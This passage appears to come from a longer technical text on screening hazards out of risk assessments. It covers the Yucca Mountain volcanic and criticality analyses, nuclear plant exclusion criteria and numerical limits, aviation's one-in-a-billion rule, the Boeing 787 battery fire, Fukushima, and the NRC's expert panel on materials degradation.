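In 2008 the EPA changed how it expressed the probability limit, from 10^−4 over 10,000 years to 10^−8 a year. The two forms give the same answer for an event that is equally likely in every year, such as a meteor strike. Rechard and colleagues point out that the two forms can give different answers for a container that fails early.

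Suppose, using an invented figure, that a flaw in a lid's weld has a probability of 5 × 10^−5 of making a container leak soon after burial. The flaw is either present from the start or absent, so the probability does not grow over time. Over 10,000 years it is still 5 × 10^−5, which is half the old limit, so the project could exclude the leak. The probability in the first year is also 5 × 10^−5, which is 5,000 times the new limit, so the project would have to keep the leak on its list. The analyst can restore the old answer by spreading the probability evenly over 10,000 years, which gives 5 × 10^−9 a year, but this misrepresents a flaw that would cause a leak soon after burial.

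The difference did not affect the decision here. The repository would have held about 11,000 containers, and the project team thought one or two might fail early, so they kept early failure on the list.

The annual form also allows more risk over longer periods. A constant frequency of 10^−8 a year comes to one chance in 100 over a million years, the period over which DOE eventually had to estimate doses. But for most entries, the rules based screening on the first 10,000 years, and an entry excluded for that period stayed excluded afterwards. The exceptions were earthquakes, volcanic activity, climate change and general corrosion, which DOE had to assess over the full million years.

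### Volcanic intrusion: kept

Seven small volcanoes have formed within 47 km of the site in the last 1.6 million years. The danger was that a dike, a sheet of magma that pushes through cracks in the rock, would spread from a new volcano into the tunnels. A new eruption from one of the existing volcanoes would not reach the waste.

The project estimated the frequency in two parts. One was the rate at which volcanoes form in the region, and the other was the fraction of them that would send a dike into the repository. A calculation from the 1980s used a regional rate of 5.6 × 10^−6 a year. About one new volcano in 190 would hit the repository, given its area and a dike 4 km long:

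5.6 × 10^−6 × 1/190 ≈ 2.9 × 10^−8 a year

That is about three times the limit. Later work changed the figure little. In 1996 the project asked ten experts, chosen from 70 nominees, to weigh the competing geological models. Their mean estimate was 1.5 × 10^−8 a year, which became 1.7 × 10^−8 after an adjustment for the final layout. This gives a probability of 1.7 × 10^−4 over 10,000 years, which is above the limit of 10^−4, so volcanic intrusion stayed on the hazard list.

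The margin was small compared with the uncertainty. The experts' estimates, adjusted for the 2000 design, ranged from 7 × 10^−10 at the 5th percentile to 5 × 10^−8 at the 95th, a factor of about 70. If the distribution was roughly symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its median was near 6 × 10^−9, below the limit, and a rule based on the median would have excluded the event on the same evidence.

Critics mostly argued for higher figures. In 2000, scientists working for the NRC proposed a range of 10^−8 to 10^−7 a year. A researcher funded by the State of Nevada, which supported several critical studies, estimated a rate as high as 3.14 × 10^−7, but that estimate relied on eruption rates from more active volcanic fields elsewhere. Because DOE kept the event, most of this dispute didn't matter for the screening, though it still affected the calculated dose. To exclude the event, DOE would have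 had to defend a figure just below the limit against all of these critics.

An eruption would carry waste into the air only if the dike produced a vent inside the repository (probability 0.28) and the vent struck a waste package (0.297). Multiplying these by the frequency of intrusion gives about 1.4 × 10^−9 a year, well below the limit, but the project still kept eruption as a branch of intrusion. If analysts may divide an event into ever narrower entries, they can eventually make each one improbable enough to exclude, so a probability limit means little without a rule on how broad an entry should be.

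### Nuclear criticality: excluded

Criticality, a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, had been on waste specialists' lists since the 1970s. It became a public issue late in 1994, when two scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory claimed that buried plutonium could explode like an atomic bomb. Their calculation used 108 kg of plutonium, about two and a half times what a typical container of commercial fuel would hold. Colleagues at the laboratory replied that rock and water were very unlikely to gather the plutonium into the necessary shape, and that the reaction would release less than 42 gigajoules, not the claimed 630.

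In 1995 DOE and the NRC agreed to work out a procedure for screening criticality before the licence application. A 1997 workshop listed 31 sequences that could lead to criticality. By 2008 the team had arranged these as 16 entries, one for each combination of four causes (early container failure, earthquakes, volcanic activity and rockfall) and four settings. The settings were a container with its contents intact, a container with its contents degraded, the tunnel floor and the surrounding rock.

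The companion volume gives four conditions that all have to hold:

- Something breaks the container open.
- Water gets in, because it slows the neutrons and so helps the reaction.
- The material that should absorb neutrons is missing or has separated from the fuel.
- Enough fissile material collects in a suitable shape.

One of these conditions alone can be too likely to exclude. The volume's figures for earthquakes that move a fault far enough to break containers of commercial fuel add up to a probability of about 7 × 10^−4 over 10,000 years, seven times the limit. The probability of criticality by this route falls below the limit only because the other conditions must also hold. The analysts assigned a probability of one to many further necessary events, which made their estimate higher than it might have been.

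They found that the result depended mainly on loading mistakes, such as giving a container too little neutron absorber or too many fuel assemblies that still held a lot of fissile material. For errors in making the absorber plates, they used error rates from similar manufacturing work. The decision, which covered the next 10,000 years, therefore depended largely on how often factory staff use the wrong metal. One such mistake could affect a whole batch of containers, so failures might not be independent, a problem that also troubled Lewis and colleagues in the control-rod calculation.

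The government's own fuel came in several hundred types, too many to analyse one by one. The team sorted them into nine groups for this analysis and examined one representative case from each, chosen so that the limits set for it would also cover the rest of its group. Fuels outside those limits would need further analysis.

Rechard and colleagues report that the project added up the probabilities for all the causes and settings, and that the total was below the limit of 10^−4 over 10,000 years. They do not give the total, so the margin is unclear. Bechtel SAIC, the contractor then running the work, had recommended exclusion in an earlier version, *Screening Analysis of Criticality Features, Events, and Processes for License Application* (2004), because the "total probability per package" was below the limit. If that means the chance for a single container, it is a weak test, because 11,000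 containers just under the limit would be expected to produce about one chain reaction. Bechtel SAIC described the analysis as a draft demonstration of the method, and Sandia updated it in 2008.

The exclusion also depended heavily on the 10,000-year window. In the 2000 assessment, containers hardly corroded in that time, so the project formally evaluated criticality only for the case where it follows a volcanic intrusion. The argument is weaker for later periods, when corrosion would open more containers, but the rules did not require DOE to screen criticality again for those periods.

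### Review from outside

NRC staff reviewed the list after the 2000 assessment and made 20 general comments. They asked for clearer descriptions, better technical reasons for exclusions and some additional entries. They also asked how the first lists originated, how DOE would keep the level of detail consistent and how it would control later changes. Above all, they wanted a trail that an auditor could follow to check that the list was comprehensive. Most of these requests concern the record of the work, and only eight of the 1,656 entries were new. But the reviewers knew much the same science as the compilers, so their failure to find more is only modest evidence that little was missing.

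The project introduced the new classification and the log of changes partly in response to the NRC's questions. For the licence application, it also gathered its reasons into one large report instead of ten. After an NRC request in 2002, the project surveyed the area's magnetism from the air and drilled for buried volcanoes, work it had planned in the 1980s and then put off. Updating the experts' study with these results raised the estimated mean frequency of volcanic intrusion to 3.1 × 10^−8 a year, close to the figure from the 1980s.

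Other candidates came from individuals. In 1988 a DOE geologist, J. S. Szymanski, proposed that earthquakes had pumped groundwater hundreds of metres upwards in the past and could do so again. Such a rise could flood a repository whose designers had counted on dry rock. His evidence was veins of calcite, which he thought rising groundwater had left behind. Calculations put the likely rise below 20 metres, and in 1992 a 17-member panel of the National Academy of Sciences unanimously found no evidence for his claim. The project regarded the matter as settled only after 2001, when geologists dated the minerals and found that hot fluids had deposited little in the past five million years. Nevada went on funding studies of the claim until 2006.

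Rechard and colleagues complain that press coverage of flooding and criticality made the project spend more on these hazards than they perhaps deserved. The extra spending was a real drawback, but the project's staff were not well placed to judge how much checking outsiders needed. The published tests also gave the public a better reason to accept the exclusions than the staff's confidence would have.

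DOE submitted its licence application in June 2008, and the NRC accepted it for review in September without approving its contents. The history by Rechard and colleagues describes what the NRC asked for and what the project changed, but reports no NRC finding that the list was complete. The Obama administration and Congress removed the project's funding in 2010, and the repository was never built. Evidence about some entries, such as faulty welds and loading errors, could have emerged within decades, but most entries concerned failures that would have taken thousands of years to appear.

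## Ruling candidates out

Analysts at nuclear power plants have more specific grounds for excluding candidates than the Yucca Mountain team had. They developed these grounds mainly for external hazards, which start outside the plant, such as floods, storms, aircraft crashes and explosions on a nearby railway. The Electric Power Research Institute, a US industry body, lists 68 external hazards. No plant can model all of them in detail, so analysts try to exclude most of them early.

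### Five grounds for excluding a hazard

The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Examination of Approaches for Screening External Hazards for Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) compares the rules of six countries and several international bodies. The lists from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and from Canada overlap heavily. Between them they give five grounds for dropping a hazard without calculating its risk:

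| Ground for exclusion | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| It does less damage than the design already withstands | A small aircraft hits a building designed for tornadoes | Both put the same kind of load on the same structures |
| It is much rarer than a similar event and its consequences are no worse | Steady high air pressure, compared with the pressure changes in a tornado | The rarer event has no extra effect of its own |
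| It cannot occur near the site | A tsunami at a plant far inland | The distance really is a barrier |
| Another entry contains it | Storm surge, filed under flooding | Whoever analyses flooding includes storm surge |
| It develops slowly enough to be dealt with | A drought lowers the river that supplies cooling water | Somebody is watching the river and has a plan |

The conditions in the last column are easy to overlook. A roof built for heavy snow can carry the same weight of volcanic ash, but ash can also clog the air filters of emergency generators. The IAEA therefore allows the comparison with the existing design only if both hazards affect the same equipment in the same way.

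A hazard filed under another can go unanalysed. For example, one analyst may move storm surge to the flooding entry, and the colleague who analyses flooding may consider only the river. In recent US licence applications, analysts no longer rule out a hazard solely because another entry covers it. They use that criterion only to identify hazards that belong to a broader class.

"It cannot occur here" is a strong claim, and the Nuclear Energy Agency found very little published work on physical upper limits for natural hazards. Some limits do exist, such as the height of a river's dykes, which limits how high the water can rise between them. But a European research project on risk assessment concluded that for many hazards, including earthquake magnitude in a seismically active region, nobody can name a maximum without first choosing a frequency. In such cases "cannot occur" means "occurs very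 rarely", and the analyst needs to estimate how rarely.

Surroundings also change. The US standard requires analysts to confirm each exclusion by walking around the plant and its neighbourhood, which might reveal a fuel depot missing from their maps. Designers of a new type of reactor cannot do this because they have no site yet. According to NRC staff positions published by Sandia National Laboratories, they state their assumptions about the site, and a company that later wants to build the reactor has to check that those assumptions hold there.

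Germany mostly avoids the problem because its rules generally have no screening criteria and instead specify how designers must deal with particular hazards. For an accidental aircraft crash, designers assume that a Phantom fighter jet hits the plant with a force that varies over time as the rules prescribe, so nobody has to argue about how often such crashes happen. This approach covers only hazards the rule-makers have thought of. All five grounds for ruling out a hazard also assume that nobody chooses when and where it occurs, which is false when there is an intelligent attacker.

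### Numerical limits at nuclear plants

If none of the five grounds applies, analysts calculate. In the United States they follow a joint standard of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society. Under its 2013 edition, they could exclude a hazard that met the criteria in the NRC's plan for reviewing licence applications. They could also exclude one if a deliberately pessimistic analysis showed either of the following:

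- The hazard damages the reactor core less than once in a million years on average, a core damage frequency below 10^−6 a year.
- The version of the hazard that the plant was designed for occurs less than once in 100,000 years (10^−5 a year), and core damage would follow in fewer than one case in ten.

The second test gives the same figure as the first, because 10^−5 × 0.1 = 10^−6. Fiely, Gaussa and colleagues (2026), of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, still give these limits for older plants in *Screening of Other External Hazards*. They explain 10^−6 as 1% of 10^−4 a year, the highest total core damage frequency at which the NRC accepts certain voluntary changes to a plant.

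Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor has an estimated core damage frequency of 4 × 10^−7 a year from internal failures such as broken pipes. A hazard just under the old limit could more than triple that frequency and still be excluded. The NRC therefore requires analysts to adjust the limit to the plant's own risk, which for the newest designs means about 10^−8 a year. Fiely and colleagues object that analysts at a safer plant have to study a meteorite strike in far more detail, even though a strike is no more likely there. They suggest using 1% of the risk from all hazards together, which would be about 2 × 10^−8 a year for the AP1000. Their employer would save work if the NRC agreed. They are right that a stricter limit doesn't make anyone safer by itself, but analysts who kept the old limit could leave out most of a safe plant's remaining risk.

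National limits for excluding a hazard differ widely. Swiss analysts may exclude one if a pessimistic estimate of its core damage frequency is below 10^−9 a year, a thousandth of the older American limit. The Nuclear Energy Agency complains that many of the documents give a number without the reason for it.

They also seldom state whether the limit applies to the mean or the median of an uncertain estimate. That choice decided the outcome for earthquakes at Yucca Mountain.

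For many rare hazards, the estimate rests on a record with no events in it. Fiely and colleagues needed the frequency of solar flares larger than any yet observed, which might damage a plant's control systems as well as the power grid. Sunspot records covering 400 years show no sign of such a flare. A standard statistical method treats an empty record as half an event:

0.5 / 400 = 1.25 × 10^−3 a year

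This is a cautious estimate. To get below 10^−5 a year by this method, an analyst would need 50,000 years of observations without an event. Lower estimates have to be based on physics or on the strength of the plant's defences.

### Aviation's limit of one in a billion

Aircraft designers use a similar limit, but they keep the dangerous condition on the list and have to show that the design makes it rare enough. For a catastrophic failure condition, which would usually destroy the aircraft and kill people on board, the limit is an average probability of 10^−9 per flight hour.

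The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) gives the history of this number in its guidance to manufacturers. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), it came from the British Civil Aviation Authority's work on Concorde. In the 1960s, the authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that failures of the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. It decided that Concorde should do no worse:

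10^−6 × 0.1 = 10^−7 per flight hour, for all system failures together

To check a design against this budget, somebody would have had to analyse every hazard and add up the probabilities, which the authority found impractical. It assumed instead that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

10^−7 / 100 = 10^−9 per flight hour, for each condition

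So the limit depends on how many such conditions an aircraft has, and nobody had listed them. If there were 1,000, all exactly at the limit, system failures would cause a catastrophe once in a million flight hours. That would equal the 1960s rate of severe accidents from all causes. To stay within the original budget, the limit would have to be 10^−10 per flight hour.

The FAA has kept the 10^−9 limit because aircraft designed under its guidance have proved acceptably safe in service. That record is good evidence for the guidance as a whole but weaker evidence for the limit, because designers must also follow a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable. The limit applies only to combinations of failures. Many conditions may also be far rarer than the limit, in which case the assumption of 100 conditions would hardly matter.

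A failure rate of 10^−9 per flight hour is too low to confirm by flying. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take more than 300 years to complete a billion hours. Designers therefore calculate the rate from the failure rates of parts, as nuclear analysts do for core melts.

### Adding up what was left out

Suppose a team excludes 200 events one at a time, each with a chance of 10^−4 over the period it is studying, the same figure as Yucca Mountain's original limit. If the events are independent, the chance that at least one of them happens is

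1 − (1 − 10^−4)^200 ≈ 0.02

The team dismissed each event as having a one-in-10,000 chance of happening, but the chance that at least one of them will happen is about one in 50. The screened-out risk includes both this combined probability and the damage the events would cause.

Two per cent is the worst case if every estimate is right, because most excluded events will be below the limit rather than at it. If they averaged a hundredth of the limit, the total would be 0.02%. A team usually stops calculating once an estimate falls below the limit, so it cannot tell which total is closer to the truth.

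The US standard now caps the total risk that analysts may exclude. *A Review of ASME/ANS PRA Standard 2022* (Jung, Jin and Kang, 2024) describes the rule for individual contributors to risk, such as fires in different parts of a plant. Analysts may exclude a contributor if it makes up less than 1% of the group's total, or if it adds less than 10^−8 a year to the core damage frequency and less than 10^−9 a year to the frequency of large early releases of radioactive material. Together, the excluded contributors must make up no more than 5% of the group's total. A further edition of the standard appeared on 15 March 2024, according to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024).

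If a group of fires has a total core damage frequency of 10^−6 a year, the cap is 5 × 10^−8. Analysts reach it after ruling out five fires just under 10^−8 each, so they have to keep the sixth, even though it meets the individual test for exclusion. NRC staff have added similar checks for new reactors.

A cap adds work because analysts need at least an upper estimate for everything they drop, and screening was meant to save them that work. It also works best for entries that have numbers. If a team excluded a drought because it develops slowly, the team has no figure to add to the sum, although staff might still fail to act in time. The team can assign such entries a rough upper bound.

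### Splitting one event into many

Splitting an event can bring its parts under the limit, as the eruption branch at Yucca Mountain showed. If the limit is 10^−4, an event with a chance of 10^−3 stays in the catalogue. But if the team divides it into 20 equally likely versions, each has a chance of 5 × 10^−5 and can be ruled out, although the total danger is the same.

Fiely and colleagues' study of meteorites shows this with realistic figures. They sorted objects into 17 bands by diameter, from 3 metres to more than 1,500. For each band they estimated how close an impact would have to be to damage the plant, mostly through the blast of air, and from that the frequency of damaging impacts at a single site. Some of the results, with damage to the plant treated as damage to the core, were as follows:

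| Diameter of object | Damaging impacts a year | Below 10^−8? |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 10 m | 9.25 × 10^−9 | Yes |
| 25 to 50 m | 3.10 × 10^−8 | No |
| 100 to 200 m | 5.14 × 10^−9 | Yes |
| 500 to 600 m | 5.17 × 10^−10 | Yes |
| Over 1,500 m | 7.94 × 10^−9 | Yes |

Sixteen of the 17 bands fall below the limit. An analyst who treated the bands as separate hazards could exclude all sixteen, although together they come to about 3.5 × 10^−8 a year, three and a half times the limit. Splitting the last band into narrower ones would allow the analyst to exclude it too. Fiely and colleagues had a good reason to use bands, since larger objects do damage from further away, and they correctly compared the total with the limit. They give the total as 6.15 × 10^−8, but their printed figures for the bands add up to about 6.6 × 10^−8. Both totals exceed the limit, so the test does not rule out meteorites.

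The remedy is to decide how broad an entry is before looking at its probability. The IAEA's numerical rules do this by requiring an estimate "over the full range of the hazard event severity". A team could also group events by their effect on the plant, so that all events that cut off outside power for a week count as one entry, whatever the cause.

Fiely and colleagues also want to exclude some events because they are too destructive. An object wider than 1,500 metres would cause a global catastrophe, and a very large eruption at Yellowstone, which the US Geological Survey puts at about one in 730,000 years, would devastate everything within 60 miles. They argue that damage to a reactor would hardly matter in comparison. This is reasonable for a plant so close that everyone around it would already be dead, but less convincing for plants further away, where survivors would also have to cope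 with a radioactive release. Fiely and colleagues accept that plants between 60 and 500 miles away need more analysis.

The Nuclear Energy Agency reports a related argument that including very rare events, such as meteorite strikes, could bias plant risk assessments, because the assessments leave out much more frequent ones, such as wars and pandemics, which recur every few decades or centuries. But if wars are common and can damage a reactor, that is a reason to add them to the catalogue, and it doesn't affect whether meteorites belong there.

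### Hazards that arrive together

Dependence between events does not raise the 2% in the earlier example, because the chance that at least one event happens can never exceed the sum of the separate chances. But dependence can make several events happen together, which undermines exclusions based on consequences.

Suppose a plant by the sea can run its cooling pumps on power from the grid or on its own diesel generators. A storm cuts the grid connection once in 1,000 years, and the analysts exclude this because the generators would take over. A flood reaches the generators once in 1,000 years, and they exclude this too because the plant would still have the grid. Each exclusion is sound if the other hazard is absent. If the two are independent, they occur in the same year with a probability of 10^−3 × 10^−3 = 10^−6, and on the same day far less often. But storms also push the sea ashore. If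 one grid-cutting storm in ten floods the generators, the plant loses all power with a frequency of

10^−3 × 0.1 = 10^−4 a year

which is a hundred times the older American limit. Neither entry contained a mistake that an analyst could have found by studying it alone.

The IAEA asks analysts to look for hazards that cause other hazards, as an earthquake causes a tsunami, and for hazards that usually come together, such as high wind and heavy rain. It also asks them to consider credible combinations of unrelated hazards. These combinations matter most when one of the hazards lasts a long time. For example, a six-month drought has an even chance of overlapping with any brief event in the same year.

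Analysts have to screen pairs of hazards as well as single ones. With 68 hazards there are 2,278 possible pairs, and many more groups of three. Analysts can screen most pairs quickly by asking whether the two hazards share a cause or whether either one disables the safeguards against the other.

Aircraft designers face the same difficulty inside the aircraft, since they usually get their 10^−9 by multiplying the probabilities of supposedly independent failures. The FAA describes three ways to check whether the failures really are independent. In a *zonal* analysis, engineers check each area of the aircraft for faults in one system that could damage another beside it. In a *particular risk* analysis, they take an outside event such as a burst tyre or a bird strike and list everything it could disable at once. In a *common mode* analysis, they look for shared weaknesses, such as the same design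 error in two computers or the same mistake by a maintenance crew. The FAA notes that these analyses may also reveal unforeseen failures, so engineers can use them to add entries to a catalogue as well as to test the exclusions.

### The Boeing 787 battery

On 7 January 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines Boeing 787 parked at Boston's Logan airport. Nine days later, a battery overheated on an All Nippon Airways 787 in flight over Japan, and the crew made an emergency landing. Regulators then grounded the 787 worldwide. The US National Transportation Safety Board traced the Boston fire to a short circuit inside one of the battery's eight cells. That cell overheated and caused the neighbouring cells to overheat too.

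During certification, Boeing's engineers considered internal short circuits and concluded that one could make a cell smoke but would not start a fire or spread to other cells. Important evidence came from a test in which engineers drove a nail into a cell to short-circuit it, and the cell smoked without burning. Boeing also estimated that a battery would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

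In effect, the engineers ruled out fire because the consequences of a short circuit seemed mild. The nail test did not justify this conclusion. A nail produces one kind of short circuit under one set of conditions, so the absence of a fire in the test did not show that fires were impossible. To rule out fire, the engineers needed a reason to believe that their test was at least as severe as anything that could happen in the aircraft.

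The estimate was that a battery would smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but the two incidents occurred before the fleet had flown 100,000. At the estimated rate, the expected number of incidents in 100,000 hours is 0.01 and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000, so it is far more likely that the estimate was wrong. Under the FAA's current guidance, meeting the 10^−9 limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can occur.

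Boeing's changes to the battery included a sealed steel enclosure that vents smoke and gas out of the aircraft. Engineers could do this without knowing exactly what had caused the short circuit, because they had put the fire back on the list of possible failures and designed the aircraft to survive it.

### The Fukushima tsunami

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, on Japan's Pacific coast, had tsunami defences, and its operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had assessed it for waves of about 6 metres. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake offshore sent waves of about 14 to 15 metres to the site, where the main reactor buildings stood about 10 metres above the sea.

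TEPCO's list included a tsunami but left out a larger one. The exclusion therefore resembles the first ground in the table, that the design already withstands anything credible. TEPCO's view of what was credible rested on an assumption about where great earthquakes happen. Engineers had mostly considered earthquakes in places with a historical record of large ones, and the stretch of seabed nearest the plant had no comparable record.

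A Japanese government panel of earthquake researchers challenged this assumption in 2002, when it concluded that a large tsunami-producing earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008, TEPCO calculated that such an earthquake could produce a wave of up to 15.7 metres at the plant. It treated the result as hypothetical and asked a committee of civil engineers to study the method further. When the accident happened in March 2011, TEPCO had built no defences against such a wave. A commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident could have been foreseen and prevented.

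A numerical limit would have helped only if TEPCO had applied it honestly to a short record. Designing for natural hazards down to a frequency of 10^−4 a year has generally worked, and a study for the British Office for Nuclear Regulation reports that external hazards have not been the dominant risk at plants built this way. But someone has to decide which wave height corresponds to that frequency. By the method used for solar flares, 400 years of records without an event cannot support an estimate below about 10^−3 a year. Geologists can extend the record by looking for sand that old tsunamis left inland, and deposits from a great tsunami in the year 869 were already known on the coast north of the plant.

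The hazards also arrived together. The earthquake cut the plant's connection to the grid, and the emergency generators started as designed. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded most of the generators and the electrical equipment that distributed their power. The cores of three reactors melted. The Nuclear Energy Agency describes the accident as directly caused by a combination of external hazards that far exceeded what the operator or the regulator had expected. An analyst who studied the earthquake alone would have assumed the generators would keep running, while one who studied the tsunami alone might have assumed the plant still had power from the grid. The reactors were also side by side, so one wave disabled several at once. The IAEA's 2016 guidance includes separate screening rules for sites with more than one reactor.

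### What to write down

Canada's standard for plant risk assessments requires analysts to justify both their screening method and the reason for each exclusion. "Low probability" or "not credible" in the last column of a spreadsheet is not enough for this. A later reader needs the argument, the assumptions it depends on and the observations that would reopen it. With hindsight, the two failed exclusions might have looked like this:

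| | Battery fire | Tsunami above the defences |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate | A short circuit in one cell starts a fire that spreads to the others | A wave floods the emergency power supply |
| Argument for exclusion | A cell pierced by a nail smoked but did not burn | The largest credible wave is about 6 metres |
| Assumptions | No short circuit in service is worse than the nail; batteries in the aircraft behave like those tested | Great earthquakes occur only where history records them |
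| Related entries | Overheating of adjacent cells | Loss of the grid in the same earthquake |
| Reopen if | Any battery burns or overheats in testing or service; the cell, charger or enclosure changes | Researchers place a great earthquake nearer the plant; geologists find traces of a larger wave |

Writing the exclusion out this way lets someone who knows little about batteries or earthquakes see its weak points. A reviewer can ask, for example, why a nail should be the worst case. If the exclusion has a number, the record should also give its uncertainty, whether the limit applies to the mean or the median, and the current total for the excluded entries.

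At Fukushima, the conditions in the last row were met years before the tsunami. The government panel's conclusion in 2002 met one of them, and TEPCO's calculation in 2008 put the wave well above the assumed maximum. So the record also needs to name a person who must act when a condition is met, and give them a deadline. It should also state the entry's status in the meantime. Further study may take years, and until it is finished it is safer to keep the hazard in the catalogue and protect against it, for example by moving a spare generator to higher ground.

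## Ranking failure modes that are poorly understood

Some candidate failure modes meet none of the grounds for exclusion, yet nobody can calculate how often they will occur. In 2002, inspectors at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found one such failure well advanced. Cooling water containing boric acid had leaked through a cracked nickel-alloy tube in the lid of the reactor's pressure vessel, and the acid had eaten through the thick steel around the tube. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held the pressure at that spot. A neighbouring tube of the same design had also leaked, but the steel beside it was almost untouched. Specialists could not readily explain the difference, though the second leak may have started later.

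The NRC then asked eight materials specialists from five countries to look for other parts of US reactors that might degrade, including in ways not yet seen at any plant. They worked from August 2004 to August 2005, and the NRC's *Expert Panel Report on Proactive Materials Degradation Assessment* (2007) describes their method and results. They considered 16 degradation mechanisms, such as pitting, fatigue and swelling under radiation. The design codes for existing US reactors had specifically addressed only a few of these.

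### Three scores instead of one

For each combination of component and mechanism, every panel member gave three separate scores:

| Score | Susceptibility: can significant damage occur under plausible conditions? | Confidence in the susceptibility score | Knowledge of what controls the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not considered an issue | – | – |
| 1 | Some conceptual basis for concern | Low | Poor understanding, little data |
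| 2 | Strong basis for concern, or a few cases in plants | Moderate | Some basis for a rough estimate |
| 3 | Compelling evidence, or many cases in plants | High | Extensive, consistent data |

An expert may be confident that a weld will crack, because similar welds have cracked elsewhere, without knowing which combination of stress, temperature and water chemistry determines when. For certain nickel-alloy welds in the pressure vessel, the panel's average confidence in the cracking score was 3, but its average knowledge score was about 2.

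The panel warned that its susceptibility scores were not probabilities. It also kept the scores separate, which avoids the invalid multiplication in FMEA's risk priority number. But it averaged its members' ratings for each score, which is a milder form of the same error.

### A bolt beside the reactor core

Baffle bolts hold in place the steel plates that surround the nuclear fuel. Neutrons from the fuel strike the bolts for decades and knock atoms out of position. The panel gave these scores to high-strength baffle bolts that receive a high dose:

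| Mechanism | Susceptibility | Knowledge | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress corrosion cracking: tension and hot water together crack the metal | 3 (most common score) | 1.88 | Light red |
| Irradiation creep: the stretched bolt slowly loses its grip | 2.57 | 1.88 | Light red |
| Swelling: empty sites in the metal gather into voids | 2.14 | 2.00 | Light red |
| Loss of fracture resistance: the bolt becomes brittle | 1.71 | 1.88 | Light yellow |

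Red means high susceptibility, yellow medium and green low. A light shade means engineers probably know too little to prevent the damage, and a dark shade means they may know enough.

The panel scored these bolts high because the damage builds up with the dose, and there was too little experience or laboratory data at high doses to dismiss it. An analyst who counted failures would have estimated a low rate, since experience with the bolts had generally been very good. Nobody knew at what dose swelling would begin in a commercial reactor. The mechanisms can also make one another worse, since a bolt that swells a lot loses much of its toughness.

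To exclude swelling, an analyst would have to show that it is too rare to matter or that it does no harm. Both arguments depend on the radiation dose at which swelling begins, which nobody has measured. If no bolt will reach that dose in the reactor's lifetime, the analyst can remove the entry. Otherwise, the owners may have to replace bolts. Excluding swelling without knowing the dose would be a guess, so the sensible next step is to irradiate samples or examine old bolts. In the meantime, the owners can inspect the bolts and replace bad ones, although a sound inspection schedule also depends on how fast cracks grow.

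Where knowledge is high, engineers can move straight to prevention. For example, fast-flowing water can wear away the carbon-steel supports of steam-generator tubes. The panel scored this wear at 2.25 for susceptibility and 2.38 for knowledge. Designers already had models to predict it, as well as better designs and chemicals to reduce it.

The scheme is weakest where both susceptibility and knowledge are low. Under the NRC's report, engineers would deal with green entries last, but a low susceptibility score from people who barely understand a mechanism is poor evidence of safety. Confidence scores should reveal this problem, but they do not affect the colour. The rules also recorded a confidence of 3 for anyone who gave a susceptibility of 0, so an expert who was unsure about a 0 could not record that doubt.

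### How disagreement affects the colour

Members scored in private, and the organisers did not ask them to reach a consensus. The organisers chose each entry's colour using either the average susceptibility or the most common score, whichever was higher. If the result was exactly 1 or 2, on the border between two colours, a single higher score moved the entry up.

Suppose eight members give a weld the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The average is 1.875, which would make the entry yellow, but the entry becomes red because the most common score is 2 and one member scored it higher. This bias toward red is sensible if missing a failure is worse than doing an unnecessary study. A single high score is not always enough to make an entry red, since one 3 among seven 1s produces only a yellow entry, with a mark to show that somebody disagreed.

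Knowledge scores had no comparable protection. The shade is light if all eight members give a 2, but dark if one of them gives a 3 instead. The NRC acknowledges in its report that these two cases are nearly the same. For the nickel-alloy welds in the pressure vessel, members' knowledge scores ranged from low to high, and the average put the entry just inside the dark shade. Yet according to the accompanying text, there was not enough knowledge to prevent cracking in such welds in general. Anyone using the colours to decide what research to fund would also have to read the individual scores.

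### The phenomena identification and ranking table

The panel adapted a method that the NRC had used many times, the phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT). The organisers of a PIRT define the problem, the equipment and the conditions, and collect what is already known. They then choose a *figure of merit*, a measurable result that matters for safety, such as the highest temperature the fuel reaches in an accident. Experts list everything that could affect this result and rank each item separately for its importance and for how well it is understood. Items that are important but poorly understood become the top priorities for research.

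The method is also used for questions unrelated to corrosion. In *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Technique (PIRT) Exercise*, Coles, Short and colleagues (2020) used it to rank the states a reactor passes through during a shutdown.

The materials panel changed the method by ranking susceptibility instead of importance. It did not consider what would happen if a component failed, so a small weld on an instrument line could get the same colour as a weld on the pressure vessel. In terms of Kaplan and Garrick's triplets, the panel described the scenarios and gave a rough substitute for their probability, but left out the damage. The NRC assigned a separate programme to assess the components' importance to risk.

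The panel also mostly assessed components one at a time. It considered a few chains of damage, such as boric acid leaking from a flange and corroding the bolts, but did not generally examine how a failing part would affect its neighbours. This is a serious gap in a study prompted by Davis-Besse, where a crack in one metal led to the destruction of another.

### What the panels flagged

The 2007 panel sorted 2,203 parts of a pressurized water reactor into 386 groups. It coloured 48 groups red (19 of them light red), 117 light yellow, 163 dark yellow and 58 green.

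Members generally gave a susceptibility score of 3 only when a mechanism had already damaged operating plants, so red entries often describe known problems. The light yellow entries are closer to predictions. They include damage that had rarely appeared in plants but that laboratory results gave good reason to expect, and that nobody yet knew how to prevent.

The second study looked ahead to 80 years of operation instead of 40. According to the NRC's *Expanded Materials Degradation Assessment (EMDA)* (2014), the main cases of high susceptibility and low knowledge in pressurized water reactors in 2007 had been:

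- fatigue in socket welds, which join small pipes to fittings
- stress corrosion cracking in welds between different metals
- radiation damage to stainless steel.

For boiling water reactors there was only one, the cracking of a steel bolt in the main steam system.

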